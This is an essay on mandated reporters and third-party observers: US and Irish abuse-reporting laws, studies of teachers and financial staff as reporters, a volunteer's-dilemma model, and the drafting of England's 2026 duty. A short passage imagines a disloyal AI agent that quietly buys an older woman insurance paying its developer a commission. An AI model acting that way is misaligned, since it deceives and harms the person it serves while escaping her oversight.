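# Mandated reporters and third-party observers as substitutes for complaints from the vulnerable

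## Why some people cannot complain, and what a duty to report is meant to do

A mandated reporter is someone the law requires to report suspected abuse or neglect to an authority. Doctors, nurses, teachers and social workers are the usual examples, and the laws mostly protect children, older people and disabled adults. In the United States, the reports go mainly to child protective services and adult protective services, the public agencies that investigate them and can arrange help. The reasoning is that people who depend on others for care often cannot complain when their carers mistreat them, so someone else has to report it.

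Most services manage without a duty to report because their customers complain. A diner who gets a bad meal notices it, complains, is usually listened to and can eat somewhere else next time. Each of these steps can fail for a small child or a person with dementia.

A child who has only lived in one household has little to compare it with, and may think regular beatings are a normal part of family life. An older man may not realise that the nephew who pays his bills has no right to the rest of the account. Others know that something is wrong but cannot say it. An infant has no words, and a person with advanced dementia may forget an assault before anyone visits. People with dementia also quite often accuse carers of stealing when nobody has stolen anything, so a true accusation can be mistaken for a symptom, which a thief can exploit. Dependence may be the hardest obstacle, because the wrongdoer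 is often the one who cooks, answers the phone and drives the person to the doctor. That person is left alone with the accused if a complaint fails, and may lose their home if it succeeds.

Hanly (2020), in *The Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect in Ireland*, notes that child victims seldom report abuse themselves, and that parents, who are responsible for a large share of confirmed incidents, rarely ask for help. Kohn, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse*, argue that outside reports may matter most when victims cannot report abuse or do not realise that their treatment is impermissible or may harm them. They cite an estimate that eleven percent of Americans aged sixty and over living in the community experience abuse in a given year. The estimate excludes people with substantial cognitive impairment, and therefore many of those least able to complain. Rates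 appear to be substantially higher among people with dementia.

### Moving the alarm to someone else

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways a legislature can oversee agencies. It concerns the US Congress, which seemed to do little direct checking of the agencies it had created. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature looks for problems itself. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), give the examples of reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, the legislature gives citizens and interest groups access to information and a route to the courts, and waits for them to object. According to the paper, legislators prefer fire alarms because others pay for the monitoring and because the alarms alert them to problems their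 voters care about.

Care systems use both patrols, such as nursing home inspections, and fire alarms, such as complaints lines. Patrols are especially useful for people who cannot complain, because they do not need the victim to say anything. But an inspector sees a home for only a few days a year, and few people would accept routine inspection of every family's kitchen and bedrooms.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe the choice more generally. Someone who has delegated a task can learn about its progress by watching directly, by asking the agent, or by listening to a knowledgeable third party. Watching uses up much of the time and effort that delegation was supposed to save. The agent usually has the information but may not want to share it, so in a care home the staff's notes are a poor source of evidence that staff are cruel to residents.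 Listening to a third party takes little effort, but the third party may have interests of its own and may mislead.

*Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) describes fire alarms as "by definition, groups affected by the agency's decisions." They work only if those groups can find out what has been done to them and act on it. A coal producer facing a new air-quality rule can do both, since it will learn of the rule and hire a lawyer. An infant with a broken rib is also affected but can do nothing about it. A reporting duty therefore gives the task of raising the alarm to a third-party observer, meaning anyone, other than the person served and the one serving them, whom the system places in a position to notice mistreatment.

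The drawback of relying on observers is that they lack the victim's personal motive to complain, which is to stop the harm. A teacher who reports a parent gains nothing personally and may lose a good deal. Kohn and colleagues list the reasons observers give themselves for staying silent: extra work, a damaged relationship with the victim or the suspect, legal entanglement, and the fear (justified or not) that the official response will be useless or make things worse. A legal duty to report is largely an attempt to outweigh those reasons.

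A duty to report can also make people report too much. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, call third parties who alert an authority "sentinels" and review what happens when their incentives differ from the authority's. In one of their examples, a dissenting judge on a US appeals panel can alert the Supreme Court to a decision that departs from its doctrine. A judge with extreme views dissents too often, so the Supreme Court learns to ignore the dissents. A protection agency is in much the same position when a nurse reports every bruise for fear of prosecution.

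Compulsion also changes what the agency can infer from a report. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, as Bawn summarises it, a source can be credible because it made a sacrifice to act, because it would be penalised for lying, or because it is known to want what the authority wants. When a doctor reports voluntarily, at some risk to the practice, the agency can infer a strong suspicion. If the doctor would be penalised for staying silent, the same report is weaker evidence. The agency hears about more cases but learns less from each report, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how many real cases the extra reports contain.

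### How the laws spread

Modern reporting laws began with doctors. In 1962 the American paediatrician Henry Kempe and colleagues published an article on "the battered-child syndrome", their name for serious injuries that adults inflict on young children. Kempe noted that physicians were reluctant to report such cases. States responded quickly. Hanly recounts that between 1963 and 1967 every US state passed a law requiring physicians to report suspected physical abuse of children. States later added other professions and other kinds of harm, including sexual abuse and neglect.

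The federal government followed with the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act (CAPTA), signed on 31 January 1974. The act gave states money for identification and prevention programmes, paid for training and research, and created a national centre to collect information, according to the official summary, Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act of 1974* (1974). To get the money, states had to bring their reporting laws into line with the act's conditions. The act remains the main federal law on the subject, and Congress last amended it on 23 December 2024, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *About CAPTA* (2026).

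Legislators largely copied mandatory reporting of elder abuse from child protection laws that were then only about fifteen years old. Kohn and colleagues count sixteen states that adopted it between 1977 and 1980, and forty-two, plus the District of Columbia, by 1990. States passed these laws despite critics' objections that pilot studies of public agencies' responses had shown no benefit, and that most older adults, unlike small children, can decide for themselves whether they want the state involved. Because legislators were copying a recent design, the spread of the laws is poor evidence that they work.

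Reporting laws also spread abroad, especially to Australia and Canada, but some countries, including Ireland, resisted them. Ireland's health department first asserted a duty to report in 1987, but it was a moral duty, not a legal one. In 1993 an official investigation into the Kilkenny incest case recommended a legal duty for designated professionals. A father had abused his daughter for fifteen years, and none of the health professionals and social workers who dealt with her in that time had intervened. Ireland still kept its voluntary system through a long series of inquiries into abuse by clergy. In 2011 a report on the diocese of Cloyne found that church authorities had failed to pass allegations to the police, against guidelines the church itself had adopted in 1996. The government then made reporting compulsory for professionals in health, education, childcare and law enforcement through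 the Children First Act of 2015, and the duty took effect on 11 December 2017.

### The path of a case

A duty to report acts at one step in a fairly long process. Someone outside the abusive relationship has to come into contact with the victim when there is a visible sign, recognise it as possible mistreatment, and report it. The agency "screens in" the report if it meets the criteria for a response, and an investigator then looks into the matter and reaches a finding. After that, the victim may or may not get help.

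The Irish cases failed at different points on this path. In Kilkenny, the investigators concluded that each professional had responded as well as they could. But there was no central record and a strong tradition of privacy, so nobody had seen more than a fragment of the case. This was mostly a failure of recognition. Threatening any one of those professionals with a fine might have changed little, although a rule that sent every fragment to one office could have helped. In the case of Brendan Smyth, a priest who abused a large number of children, the failure was in reporting. Church authorities knew about him for two decades and moved him between parishes, dioceses and countries, but nobody reported him. A legal duty addresses this kind of failure most directly.

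Because a case has to pass every stage, the shares that pass multiply. The numbers below are purely illustrative and describe no real system.

| Stage | Share that passes | Real cases left, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| An outside observer has contact with the victim | 0.6 | 600 |
| A sign is visible during that contact | 0.5 | 300 |
| The observer recognises the sign | 0.5 | 150 |
| The observer reports | 0.5 | 75 |
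| The agency screens the report in | 0.6 | 45 |
| The investigation confirms mistreatment | 0.5 | about 22 |

Although no single share looks alarming, about 978 of the 1,000 victims end up without a confirmed finding. If a new law made every observer who recognises abuse report it, and nothing else changed, the share at that stage would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the number of victims with a confirmed finding would double to 45. Raising each of the six shares by 0.1 instead would bring that number to about 64. This is the arithmetical case for working on training, contact and investigation as well as the legal duty.

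Multiplying the shares works only if each is measured among the cases that passed the previous stage. A recognition rate from an emergency department, where injuries are visible, would be far too high for neglected children whom a teacher sees fully dressed. If a victim had an independent 7.5 percent chance of being reported each year, the chance of at least one report in fifteen years would be about 69 percent. Kilkenny suggests that this figure is unreliable, because the same people tend to miss the same signs year after year.

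The table also leaves out deterrence and whether victims get help. A carer who expects a nurse to report abuse may never commit it, and the table does not count such cases. Kohn and colleagues point out that agencies may offer services while an investigation is still running, and that adults with the mental capacity to refuse services are usually allowed to. A victim may therefore get help without a confirmed finding, or refuse it after one.

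### Detection, precision and substantiation

The detection rate is the share of all real cases that reach the authority. In the example, it is 75 out of 1,000, or 7.5 percent. An agency's files don't include the cases that never reached it, so researchers have to estimate the rate with separate studies of missed cases.

A false report is one where no mistreatment occurred. Most people who make one act in good faith, for example after seeing a bruise that had an innocent cause, but a few act from malice. Precision is the share of reports that concern real mistreatment. Suppose the agency in the example receives 175 false reports along with its 75 true ones. Its precision is then 75 out of 250, or 30 percent. If a broader duty brings in 25 more true reports and 225 more false ones, detection rises from 7.5 to 10 percent, but precision falls from 30 to 20 percent. Supporters and opponents of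 the law can each cite a correct figure. Their dispute is about how much harm a missed case does compared with a needless investigation.

Agencies seldom know what share of the reports they receive are true. They record whether a report was substantiated, meaning that an investigation found enough evidence to support it under the local standard. The share of reports substantiated can differ from the share that are true, though people often treat the two as the same. A real case can go unsubstantiated because a bruise heals before the visit or the only witness is the suspect, and an investigator can also substantiate a false report. Standards and procedures also differ from place to place. Kohn and colleagues note that adult protective services vary even within a single state, so the same facts can lead to different findings in neighbouring counties.

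In the example, suppose the agency screens in 105 of the 175 false reports and mistakenly substantiates 5 of them. It then substantiates about 27 of its 150 investigations, or 18 percent, although 45 of the 150, or 30 percent, concerned real mistreatment. The substantiation rate is likely to understate mistreatment most for the people the laws exist to protect, because a toddler or a woman with advanced dementia who could not complain also cannot give the investigator a clear account.

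### The same problem with an AI agent

A similar question arises about AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as buying, booking or writing messages. An older woman's agent might renew her insurance with a policy that pays its developer a commission instead of the one that suits her. That agent would be disloyal, meaning that it serves another party's interest, or its own aim, at the expense of its beneficiary, the person it is there to serve. She sees a renewed policy and a polite message. She has no second agent to compare it with, she may not be able to follow the terms, and she may need the same agent to write the complaint. Her family may also put her doubts down to confusion about technology. Her position differs from an abused child's in many ways, above all in the severity of the harm, but a complaints line would do little for either of them. The question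 is whether relatives, carers, professionals or other automated systems could notice and report such a failure, and how many cases would get through each stage of the process.

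## Choosing who must report

A duty to report achieves nothing if it falls on people who never meet the victim, and very little if it falls on people who would lose by speaking. Mandated reporters should therefore be people who see the person regularly and don't gain by staying silent, but these two requirements tend to conflict. If a frail man lives with his daughter and a paid aide washes him every morning, they would be the first to notice a bruise, but either of them may have caused it. His optician has no reason to protect anyone but could easily miss signs of abuse, because he sees the man for only twenty minutes a year.

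### Who sees the person

The best evidence on contact with children comes from schools, because the law largely fixes when a child begins to spend time with teachers. In *Beyond Reading, Writing, and Arithmetic*, Fitzpatrick, Benson and Bondurant (2020) asked whether teachers find maltreatment that others miss, or only report children whom a doctor or neighbour would have reported anyway. They used a federal database of reports to child protective services that covered almost every US state over fourteen years. The final version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Human Resources* as Benson, Fitzpatrick and Bondurant (2025).

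Their first comparison used school-entry rules. Most states let a child start kindergarten, the first year of American schooling, only if the child turns five by a set date. In Texas, where the date is 1 September, a child born on 1 September 2005 could start in the autumn of 2010, but a child born the next day had to wait until 2011. Two such children should otherwise be alike on average, so a gap between them in reports at age five very probably comes from school. Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted the reports in 35 states from 2003 to 2015 and ordered the children by how many days their birthdays fell before or after the local date.

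Children who narrowly missed the cutoff date for starting school had about 6,300 reports at age five for each day of birth, in total across all states and years. Children who narrowly made it had 339 to 582 more, a rise of 5.4 to 9.2 percent, depending on the statistical method. If each extra report from a teacher concerned a different child, those reports would cover about 0.3 percent of all five-year-olds. Making the cutoff raised enrolment by only about sixty percentage points, since some families delay and others get exceptions, so the effect of attending school must be larger, perhaps 9 to 15 percent.

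The breakdown by reporter shows that teachers added reports without displacing other people's. Educators' reports rose by between 357 and 401, while the change in everyone else's ranged from a fall of 8 to a rise of 169, and only the rise of 169 was statistically significant. If teachers had only reported cases that someone else would otherwise have reported, other people's reports would have fallen by about as much as teachers' rose. In the most cautious estimate, over 40 percent of the extra reports were the first that anyone had made about that child, and for physical abuse the share was 55 percent.

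"Otherwise missed" can only mean missed at age five, because the children who waited met a teacher a year later, though a year is a long time for a child who is being beaten. Physical abuse made up 47 percent of the extra reports, against 18 percent of all reports at that age, so teachers seem especially likely to notice injuries. At seventeen, the children who had been able to start early had slightly fewer reports than the others, probably because some of them had already left school.

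For the second comparison, Fitzpatrick and colleagues collected term dates for 25 of the largest school districts and compared daily reports about children aged six to seventeen just before and after the start and end of each term. Reports rose by 48 to 64 percent when school started and fell by 20 to 24 percent when it finished. Educators made only 33 to 41 percent of the extra reports in autumn. Social services staff and mental health professionals also reported more, possibly because some of them work in schools or because teachers refer children to them. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence about teachers than the entry rule, but it is good evidence that a school puts a child in front of many adults at once.

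The jump is unlikely to come from school causing maltreatment, for instance when a parent punishes bad marks. Parents were the perpetrators in more than 90 percent of the cases with a known perpetrator, and term time usually reduces the hours a child spends with them. The jump also comes at once, before there are any marks to punish. A more serious problem is that investigators substantiate only about one in five reports from teachers, a lower rate than for police officers or doctors but a higher one than for other reporters. At that rate, 339 extra reports would contain about 68 substantiated ones, and many of the other 271 families probably went through an unnecessary investigation. The database also omits calls that agencies declined to follow up, and agencies screened in only 56 percent of calls in 2018. Teachers made their reports with training that varied widely between districts.

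In the spring of 2020, school closures stopped in-person contact between school staff and children almost everywhere. *Suffering in Silence* (Baron, Goldstein and Wallace, 2020) estimates that Florida received about 15,000 fewer allegations of child maltreatment in March and April than it would have without the pandemic, a shortfall of 27 percent. The researchers expected stress and lost income to make maltreatment more common during those months. Chalkbeat's *School closures meant 200K child mistreatment allegations went unreported* gives their rough national estimate of 200,000 missing allegations over the two months.

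Investigators would not have confirmed many of those allegations, and the lockdown also kept children away from doctors, grandparents and neighbours. Baron and colleagues used data on school staffing and spending to argue that the school closures caused most of the fall. Kim (2025), in *The Unintended Cost of Distance Learning*, addresses the same question by comparing US counties during the 2020–21 school year, when the pandemic was everywhere but some schools had reopened. Counties with more weeks of remote teaching had fewer screened-in allegations. Teachers working online still had a duty to report and could still see children's faces, but they apparently saw far fewer signs of maltreatment.

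School staff do not see the youngest children. In 2023, 24 of every 100,000 American infants died from maltreatment, and 42 percent of those deaths involved physical abuse, according to *Physical abuse of young children reported by medical professionals*. Infants are more likely to die from physical abuse than any other age group. For many of them, a doctor or nurse is the only trained outsider who ever undresses and examines them. Older adults don't have to be anywhere five days a week as schoolchildren do, and if one stops coming to church or the shop, people may assume that they have grown frail.

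### How many people to bind

When nobody can predict who will see the victim, a legislature can require everyone to report. A universal mandate makes every adult a mandated reporter, whereas a professional mandate names occupations. Kohn and colleagues count sixteen US states that require all or nearly all individuals to report suspected elder abuse. Most of the others name health workers, social workers, police officers and carers. Some lists are long, and Arkansas includes animal control officers while Arizona includes firefighters. This makes some sense, since animal control officers enter homes that no doctor visits.

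Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, tested the broad version for children by comparing states and territories with and without universal mandates. They used data on the 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. Neither the rate of reports nor the rate of confirmed reports differed between the two groups, but an individual report was less likely to be confirmed where the mandate was universal. Both results can hold because an analysis of some two hundred thousand individual reports can reveal a difference too small to appear in a comparison of some fifty state rates.

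This comparison covers a single year. States with universal mandates may differ from the rest in poverty, how they define abuse or how thoroughly they investigate, and any of these differences could hide a benefit. Child Trends, an American research organisation, found much the same for neglect using 2019 data. Mandated reporting policies, including universal ones, did not make reports more accurate. Child Trends measured accuracy by substantiation rates, which are an imperfect guide. Still, the confirmed reports show no sign that requiring every adult to report uncovers large numbers of abused children, and such an effect ought to be visible there.

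Part of the explanation may be that most adults have no more contact with abused children after such a law than before it. Another part may be how people behave when they know others are also watching. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), by the German sociologist Andreas Diekmann, describes a group that needs one person to make a sacrifice for the good of all. Each member would rather someone else did it, but if nobody does, they are all worse off. The paper connects this to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists Darley and Latané described in 1968.

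Suppose several nurses on a ward have seen the same finger marks on a patient's arm. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke set out the standard version, in which everyone becomes aware of the task at the same moment and decides without knowing what the others will do. Each nurse values the patient's rescue at 1. A nurse who reports loses *c* through paperwork, trouble with colleagues and perhaps a day in court, and so ends up with 1 − *c* for certain. A nurse who stays silent gets 1 if any of the others reports, and nothing if none does.

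Each nurse does better by staying silent if all the others report, and by reporting if none of them do. So if all the nurses were certain to make the same choice, each would do better by switching. In the symmetric equilibrium, each nurse is therefore indifferent and stays silent with some probability *q*. With *n* nurses, the chance that all the others stay silent is *q*ⁿ⁻¹, so silence is worth 1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this equal to 1 − *c*, the value of reporting, gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*. The chance that nobody reports is *q*ⁿ, which equals *c* × *q*.

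Suppose the burden of reporting is one fifth of the value of the rescue, so *c* is 0.2. With two nurses, each nurse's chance of staying silent, *q*, is 0.2, and the chance that nobody reports is 4 percent. With ten, *q* rises to about 0.84 and the chance that nobody reports rises to about 17 percent. The last column of the table adds a penalty for silence.

| Nurses who saw the marks | Chance that a given nurse reports | Chance that nobody reports | Chance that nobody reports if silence carries an expected penalty of 0.1 |
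|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 6% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 8% |

*Let George Do It*, a later paper on the same game, states the general result that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. In experiments, individuals do volunteer less often in larger groups, but larger groups have not been more likely to leave the task undone. It is therefore safer to conclude that a ninth or tenth observer of the same bruise adds little than that they make a report less likely.

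The model also assumes that all the observers have seen the same thing, which is often false. In the Kilkenny case, each professional knew a different part of what was happening. A teacher who sees a child's weight loss and a neighbour who hears shouting at night are not waiting for each other to report, as the nurses are, so requiring both to report can raise the detection rate. Extra observers are useful mostly when they see the person at different times or see different things.

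A legal duty to report changes the calculation by penalizing silence. If each silent nurse expects a penalty *s*, whatever the others do, the equation becomes *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c* − *s*. With *s* at 0.1, half of *c*, the chance that all ten nurses stay silent falls from 17 to 8 percent. Once *s* reaches *c*, every nurse reports, and the agency receives ten reports about the same case. But the expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it, and that chance is tiny. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of Iowa that found four charges of failing to report dependent adult abuse in about a decade. Courts dismissed three, and the fourth ended in a fine. None of the nine authors personally knew of anyone who had lost a professional licence for failing to report.

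So the threat can do little by itself unless observers greatly overestimate it. The duty may work better as an excuse, because a nurse can tell an angry colleague that the law left no choice, which lowers *c*. An institution can also keep observers from waiting for one another to report by making one named person answerable for each patient. But that person may be away, or may be the abuser, so a sensible version also names a second person who works separately from the first.

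### Who gains by silence

Doctors and teachers are useful reporters partly because they have little at stake in the household. They may lose something by reporting, but they don't gain an inheritance, keep a home or avoid prison by staying silent.

People close to a victim often have reasons not to report abuse. In a random sample of 1,051 reports of elder financial exploitation, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found family members among the suspects in 36 percent, caregivers in 25 percent and strangers in 51 percent (a report can name more than one kind of suspect). The average loss was $50,200 when the victim knew the culprit and $17,000 when the culprit was a stranger. These figures come from *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022). A relative who has done nothing wrong may still want to spare a brother from prosecution, or may depend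 on the same house for a place to live.

Care staff have different reasons to stay silent. They can lose friends on the night shift if they report, and they lose their jobs if inspectors close the home. They are also the only people who see the bedsores. Pennsylvania puts its duty to report almost entirely on the staff and administrators of home health agencies, adult day centres and nursing facilities. This is an excellent choice by the test of contact but a poor one by the test of interest, because when everyone in a home protects one another, no outside observer has a duty to report. Universal mandates go further and require even the abuser's wife to report. Fourteen states stop short of that and require carers to report only if they are paid.

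The pressure to keep quiet can also come from an observer's own workplace, even when the abuse happened somewhere else. A 1990 study of Alabama emergency departments by Clark-Daniels and colleagues, which Kohn and colleagues describe, asked staff about the mistreated older patients they had seen. Licensed practical nurses, who rank below registered nurses, had witnessed more cases than either the registered nurses or the doctors, but had reported none to the authorities, although the law required them to. The researchers attributed this to having to go through supervisors, the prospect of long court appearances and dissatisfaction with what the authorities did. A scheme that simply lists "hospital staff" as reporters will not change the low standing of the nurses who see the most cases.

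Bank and investment staff can see every withdrawal, even by customers who no longer leave the house and whom they may not have met for years. Kohn and colleagues list twenty states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands as specifically requiring financial firms or their staff to report suspected exploitation. California's requirement covers every officer and employee of a financial institution, while Vermont's covers only brokers, investment advisers and the people who supervise them or handle compliance and legal work.

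Reporting duties have probably not brought many more such cases to light. Carey and colleagues (2018), in another study that Kohn and colleagues review, examined all fifty states and the District of Columbia over a period when new mandatory reporting laws for elder abuse took effect. They found no significant increase in reports of financial exploitation.

Carlin and colleagues studied laws that give staff options besides reporting. In 2016 the association of North American securities regulators adopted a model law, and by the end of 2020 thirty states had similar provisions. Under the model law, a broker or adviser who suspects exploitation may call a trusted contact about the customer, which privacy rules had made difficult. The call is optional, so staff can skip it if they suspect the trusted contact of the theft. The firm may also hold back a suspicious payment for 15 to 25 days while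 it investigates.

States adopted these laws at different times, which made it possible to compare counties before and after adoption with counties elsewhere over the same months. The main measure was the number of suspected elder exploitation cases that financial firms reported to the US Treasury. Firms already had to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and the new laws did not change that rule. After adoption, reports fell by 0.186 per county per month, about 14 percent of the average of 1.3. The decline grew from about 9 percent after one year to 23 percent after two.

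A fall in reports is hard to interpret as a success, because in the school studies success meant more reports. Staff might have lost interest, or a phone call might have cleared up the suspicion and made a report unnecessary. Carlin and colleagues therefore checked crimes that local police had recorded in an FBI database. Financial crimes against people over 65 also fell, and the drop was larger for more valuable thefts. The most plausible explanation is that exploitation really declined, at least for money that passes through a broker or adviser.

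Carlin and colleagues call these laws permissive, because they neither reward staff for catching abuse nor punish them for missing it. But under a clause of the model law quoted by Kohn and colleagues, staff who reasonably believe that exploitation is occurring "shall promptly notify" adult protective services and the state securities regulator. Staff can choose whether to call the trusted contact or hold a payment, but they must report, so the study cannot show that permitting reports works better than requiring them. Its result probably differs from Carey's because these laws also give staff the power to act. Stolen money is hard to recover once it has left the account, so a report on its own saves little. According to the head of Alabama's securities division, staff settle nine cases in ten by calling the trusted contact, and they hold a payment only as a last resort.

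More recent figures come from Minnesota, where financial institutions can place three-week holds. DeLiema (2025), in *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety*, counts 638 investigations there in 2024 that followed referrals for a hold, twice as many as in 2022. Holds followed in 19 percent of these cases and protected $8 million.

Financial staff have interests of their own, which may help explain why the Carlin study found brokers less effective than investment advisers. Advisers must put the client's interests first and usually charge a percentage of the money they manage, so an adviser loses income when a nephew empties the account. Brokers owe a weaker duty and typically earn commissions, so a broker may profit from the sale that raises the nephew's cash. About 85 percent of advisers are also registered as brokers, however, which blurs the comparison. An adviser's interest in keeping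 the money could also lead them to block withdrawals that the customer really wants. But Carlin and colleagues found no increase in regulatory actions against advisers after the laws took effect, and Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* reports no rise in misuse or complaints.

### When few outsiders visit

The new powers did the most good in counties where older people were most isolated, since an extra observer matters more to someone who has hardly any. Carlin and colleagues measured isolation by Facebook friendships and by the number of religious congregations per person.

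Suppose an 88-year-old woman with dementia lives with her son. A paid aide comes on weekdays, the son sits in on her two medical appointments a year, and her pension goes into an account he manages. Under a universal mandate, her neighbours would have a duty to report, but they haven't seen her since the spring. The son sees the most, but he also has the most to lose from a report. The remaining candidates are the aide, the doctor and the bank. The scheme's designer can change how much each sees and whom each depends on.

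The aide has by far the most contact with the woman, so it matters a great deal who hires the aide. If the son can dismiss her, she risks her income by reporting. An agency that can move her to another client reduces that risk, although the agency may not want to lose the son's business. The doctor has little to gain by staying silent and could easily see the woman alone for ten minutes at each appointment, but she has only two appointments a year. The bank can monitor her account all year but has no way to notice physical injuries.

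Another option is to pay for new contact, such as a monthly visit from a nurse whom the son neither chooses nor pays. These visits would be the closest equivalent to a child's contact with teachers, and the school studies are the main reason to expect them to find cases that others miss. But those studies concern children, whom teachers see for hours on most weekdays, so a monthly visit would probably find much less. The visits would also intrude on the mother, who might well refuse them if she could. Without the money or consent for these visits, the designer has to rely on the aide. It is then better to have someone other than the son employ the aide, and to have the bank watch the account separately, than to extend the duty to report to neighbours who never see the mother.

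## Writing the duty: trigger, recipient, exceptions and protection

An aide with a legal duty to report has to know which harms count, how sure she must be, whom to call and how soon. She will also want to know what happens if she doesn't report, and whether her client's son can sue or fire her if she does. Legislatures have answered these questions very differently.

England has one of the newest duties. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) requires adults who work or volunteer with children to report suspected child sex offences. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Mandatory reporting of child sexual abuse* (2026), a notice from the British children's charity NSPCC. The duty is not yet in force. In June, Jones, a Home Office minister, told Parliament that she expected it to start no earlier than twelve months after the Act became law (*Offences against Children*, 2026).

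### Which harms and which people

The English duty covers only sexual offences, so a swimming coach who learns that a father beats his daughter has no duty under the Act to tell anyone. Ireland's Children First Act of 2015 also covers assault, ill-treatment and neglect that seriously affect a child. American elder laws commonly add financial exploitation, and many include self-neglect, where an older person fails to look after herself and there is no wrongdoer.

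Elder laws also have to define whom they protect. Kohn and colleagues find that most states require reports only about people with a disability or some other limiting condition, while a substantial minority require them about anyone above a certain age. Some states in the larger group count "infirmities of aging" as a limiting condition, so in about half the states old age or its ordinary effects can be enough to require a report. If a healthy seventy-year-old lawyer tells her doctor that her husband hits her, the doctor may have to report it, even though the lawyer is able to complain for herself.

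Nearly all states require reports of past abuse even if the abuser has died or can no longer reach the victim. Illinois is unusual in limiting the duty to abuse within the past twelve months. The English duty has no time limit. Reporting an old offence matters a great deal if the offender still teaches, but seems unlikely to protect anyone if the offender has died.

### How much suspicion

South Carolina's general duty applies to people with "actual knowledge" that someone has abused a vulnerable adult. Florida's also applies to anyone with "reasonable cause to suspect" it, and most American laws use similar words without saying how probable the abuse must be. A legislature could set that threshold by comparing how much harm it thinks each kind of mistake does. If missing a real case does nine times as much harm as a needless investigation, a report is worthwhile whenever the chance of abuse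 exceeds 10 percent.

Most doctors say they would need far more than that. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania, where the law requires reports, with 1,581 in Germany, where it only permits them. The German legal threshold is *gewichtige Anhaltspunkte*, or "weighty evidence". Each doctor marked on a scale how probable abuse would have to be to reach the legal threshold. Among the Americans, 68.5 percent chose 50 percent or more, as did 78.2 percent of the Germans. The most common answer was 50 percent among the Americans and 80 percent among the Germans.

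The doctors also imagined a list of possible explanations for a child's injuries, ordered from most to least likely, and marked how high abuse would have to rank. Only 48.1 percent of the Americans and 63.0 percent of the Germans required it to be in the top three. Almost a quarter of the Americans would have accepted a rank below fifth.

These answers contradict the earlier ones. If only one explanation can be true, the probabilities add up to at most 100 percent, so the second-ranked explanation has a probability of at most 50 percent and the sixth-ranked at most about 17 percent. A doctor who requires a probability above 50 percent should therefore accept only the top-ranked explanation, yet many doctors who wanted a high probability also accepted a low rank.

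The answers varied more within each country than between the two, so a legal duty evidently does not give doctors a shared idea of the threshold. The comparison is fairly weak, because the American answers date from 2005, while the German ones date from 2019 and 2020 and came from only about 9 percent of the doctors who received the survey. But neither problem explains why the same doctor would give two incompatible answers.

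The drafters of the English Act avoided a general threshold. The duty arises in five situations "and no others":

- The adult witnesses a child sex offence.
- A child communicates something that would make a reasonable person in the same line of work suspect one.
- Someone communicates something that would make such a person suspect the speaker of one.
- The adult sees an image or hears a recording that appears to be of an offence.
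- The adult sees an image that it may be an offence to possess.

This list fits the failure that led to the law. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that a seven-year public inquiry heard from many victims who had told a responsible adult about sexual abuse, but nobody then informed the authorities. A teacher usually knows whether a pupil has told her about abuse, so she has less to interpret than an American doctor does.

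The list also leaves out many grounds for suspicion. A nursery worker who notices an injury that suggests sexual abuse has no duty under the Act if she saw no offence and the baby cannot tell her anything. A teacher has no duty either if a pupil's mother says that the stepfather is abusing the girl, because the information comes from neither the child nor the suspect. Both are free to report, and most people in their position probably would. But the duty is weakest for children who cannot speak, who most need someone to report for them.

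### How fast and to whom

Irish reports go to Tusla, the state's child and family agency. In England the adult may report to either the police or the local authority, and must do so "as soon as practicable". The adult may wait up to seven days while an immediate report would endanger a child involved. This could matter if the suspect lives with the child and would learn of the report before anyone could protect her.

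The English Act also deals with several observers who each leave the report to the others. Only one of them has to report. A newly qualified teacher can pass a disclosure to the school's safeguarding lead and wait, if she reasonably believes that the lead will report it within the seven days. After that, she must report it herself unless someone tells her that the report has been made and she reasonably believes it.

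This is a sensible rule, because reports may never leave an institution, and having to go through supervisors was one of the obstacles for the practical nurses in Alabama. The English Act also makes it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to do anything intended to stop or deter someone from making a required report. A head teacher who tells a colleague to think of the school's reputation could therefore face a much heavier penalty than the colleague who then doesn't report.

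### Exceptions

Most exceptions protect relationships in which people will speak only if they expect secrecy. Kansas exempts the staff of domestic violence centres. The District of Columbia exempts social workers and health professionals whose client or patient is the suspected abuser. Oregon exempts lawyers if disclosing what a client told them would be "detrimental" to the client, though the state bar advises that mere embarrassment does not count. In England, ministers may exempt services whose confidentiality serves children's interests, which could include helplines.

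The English Act exempts some consensual sexual activity between children aged thirteen or over, if the adult is satisfied that a report would be inappropriate. Without this exception, a school nurse might have to report two fifteen-year-olds to the police because one of them asked her about contraception.

Confession has caused more argument. If a man admits to a priest that he has abused a child, this would seem to meet the third of the five conditions, but the duty covers only what an adult learns in the course of certain activities with children. *New law says clergy 'not legally bound to report' disclosures of abuse* (Premier Christian News, August 2026) reported that hearing confessions is not one of them, so priests would have no legal duty to report what they hear there. The National Secular Society called this "an indefensible loophole".

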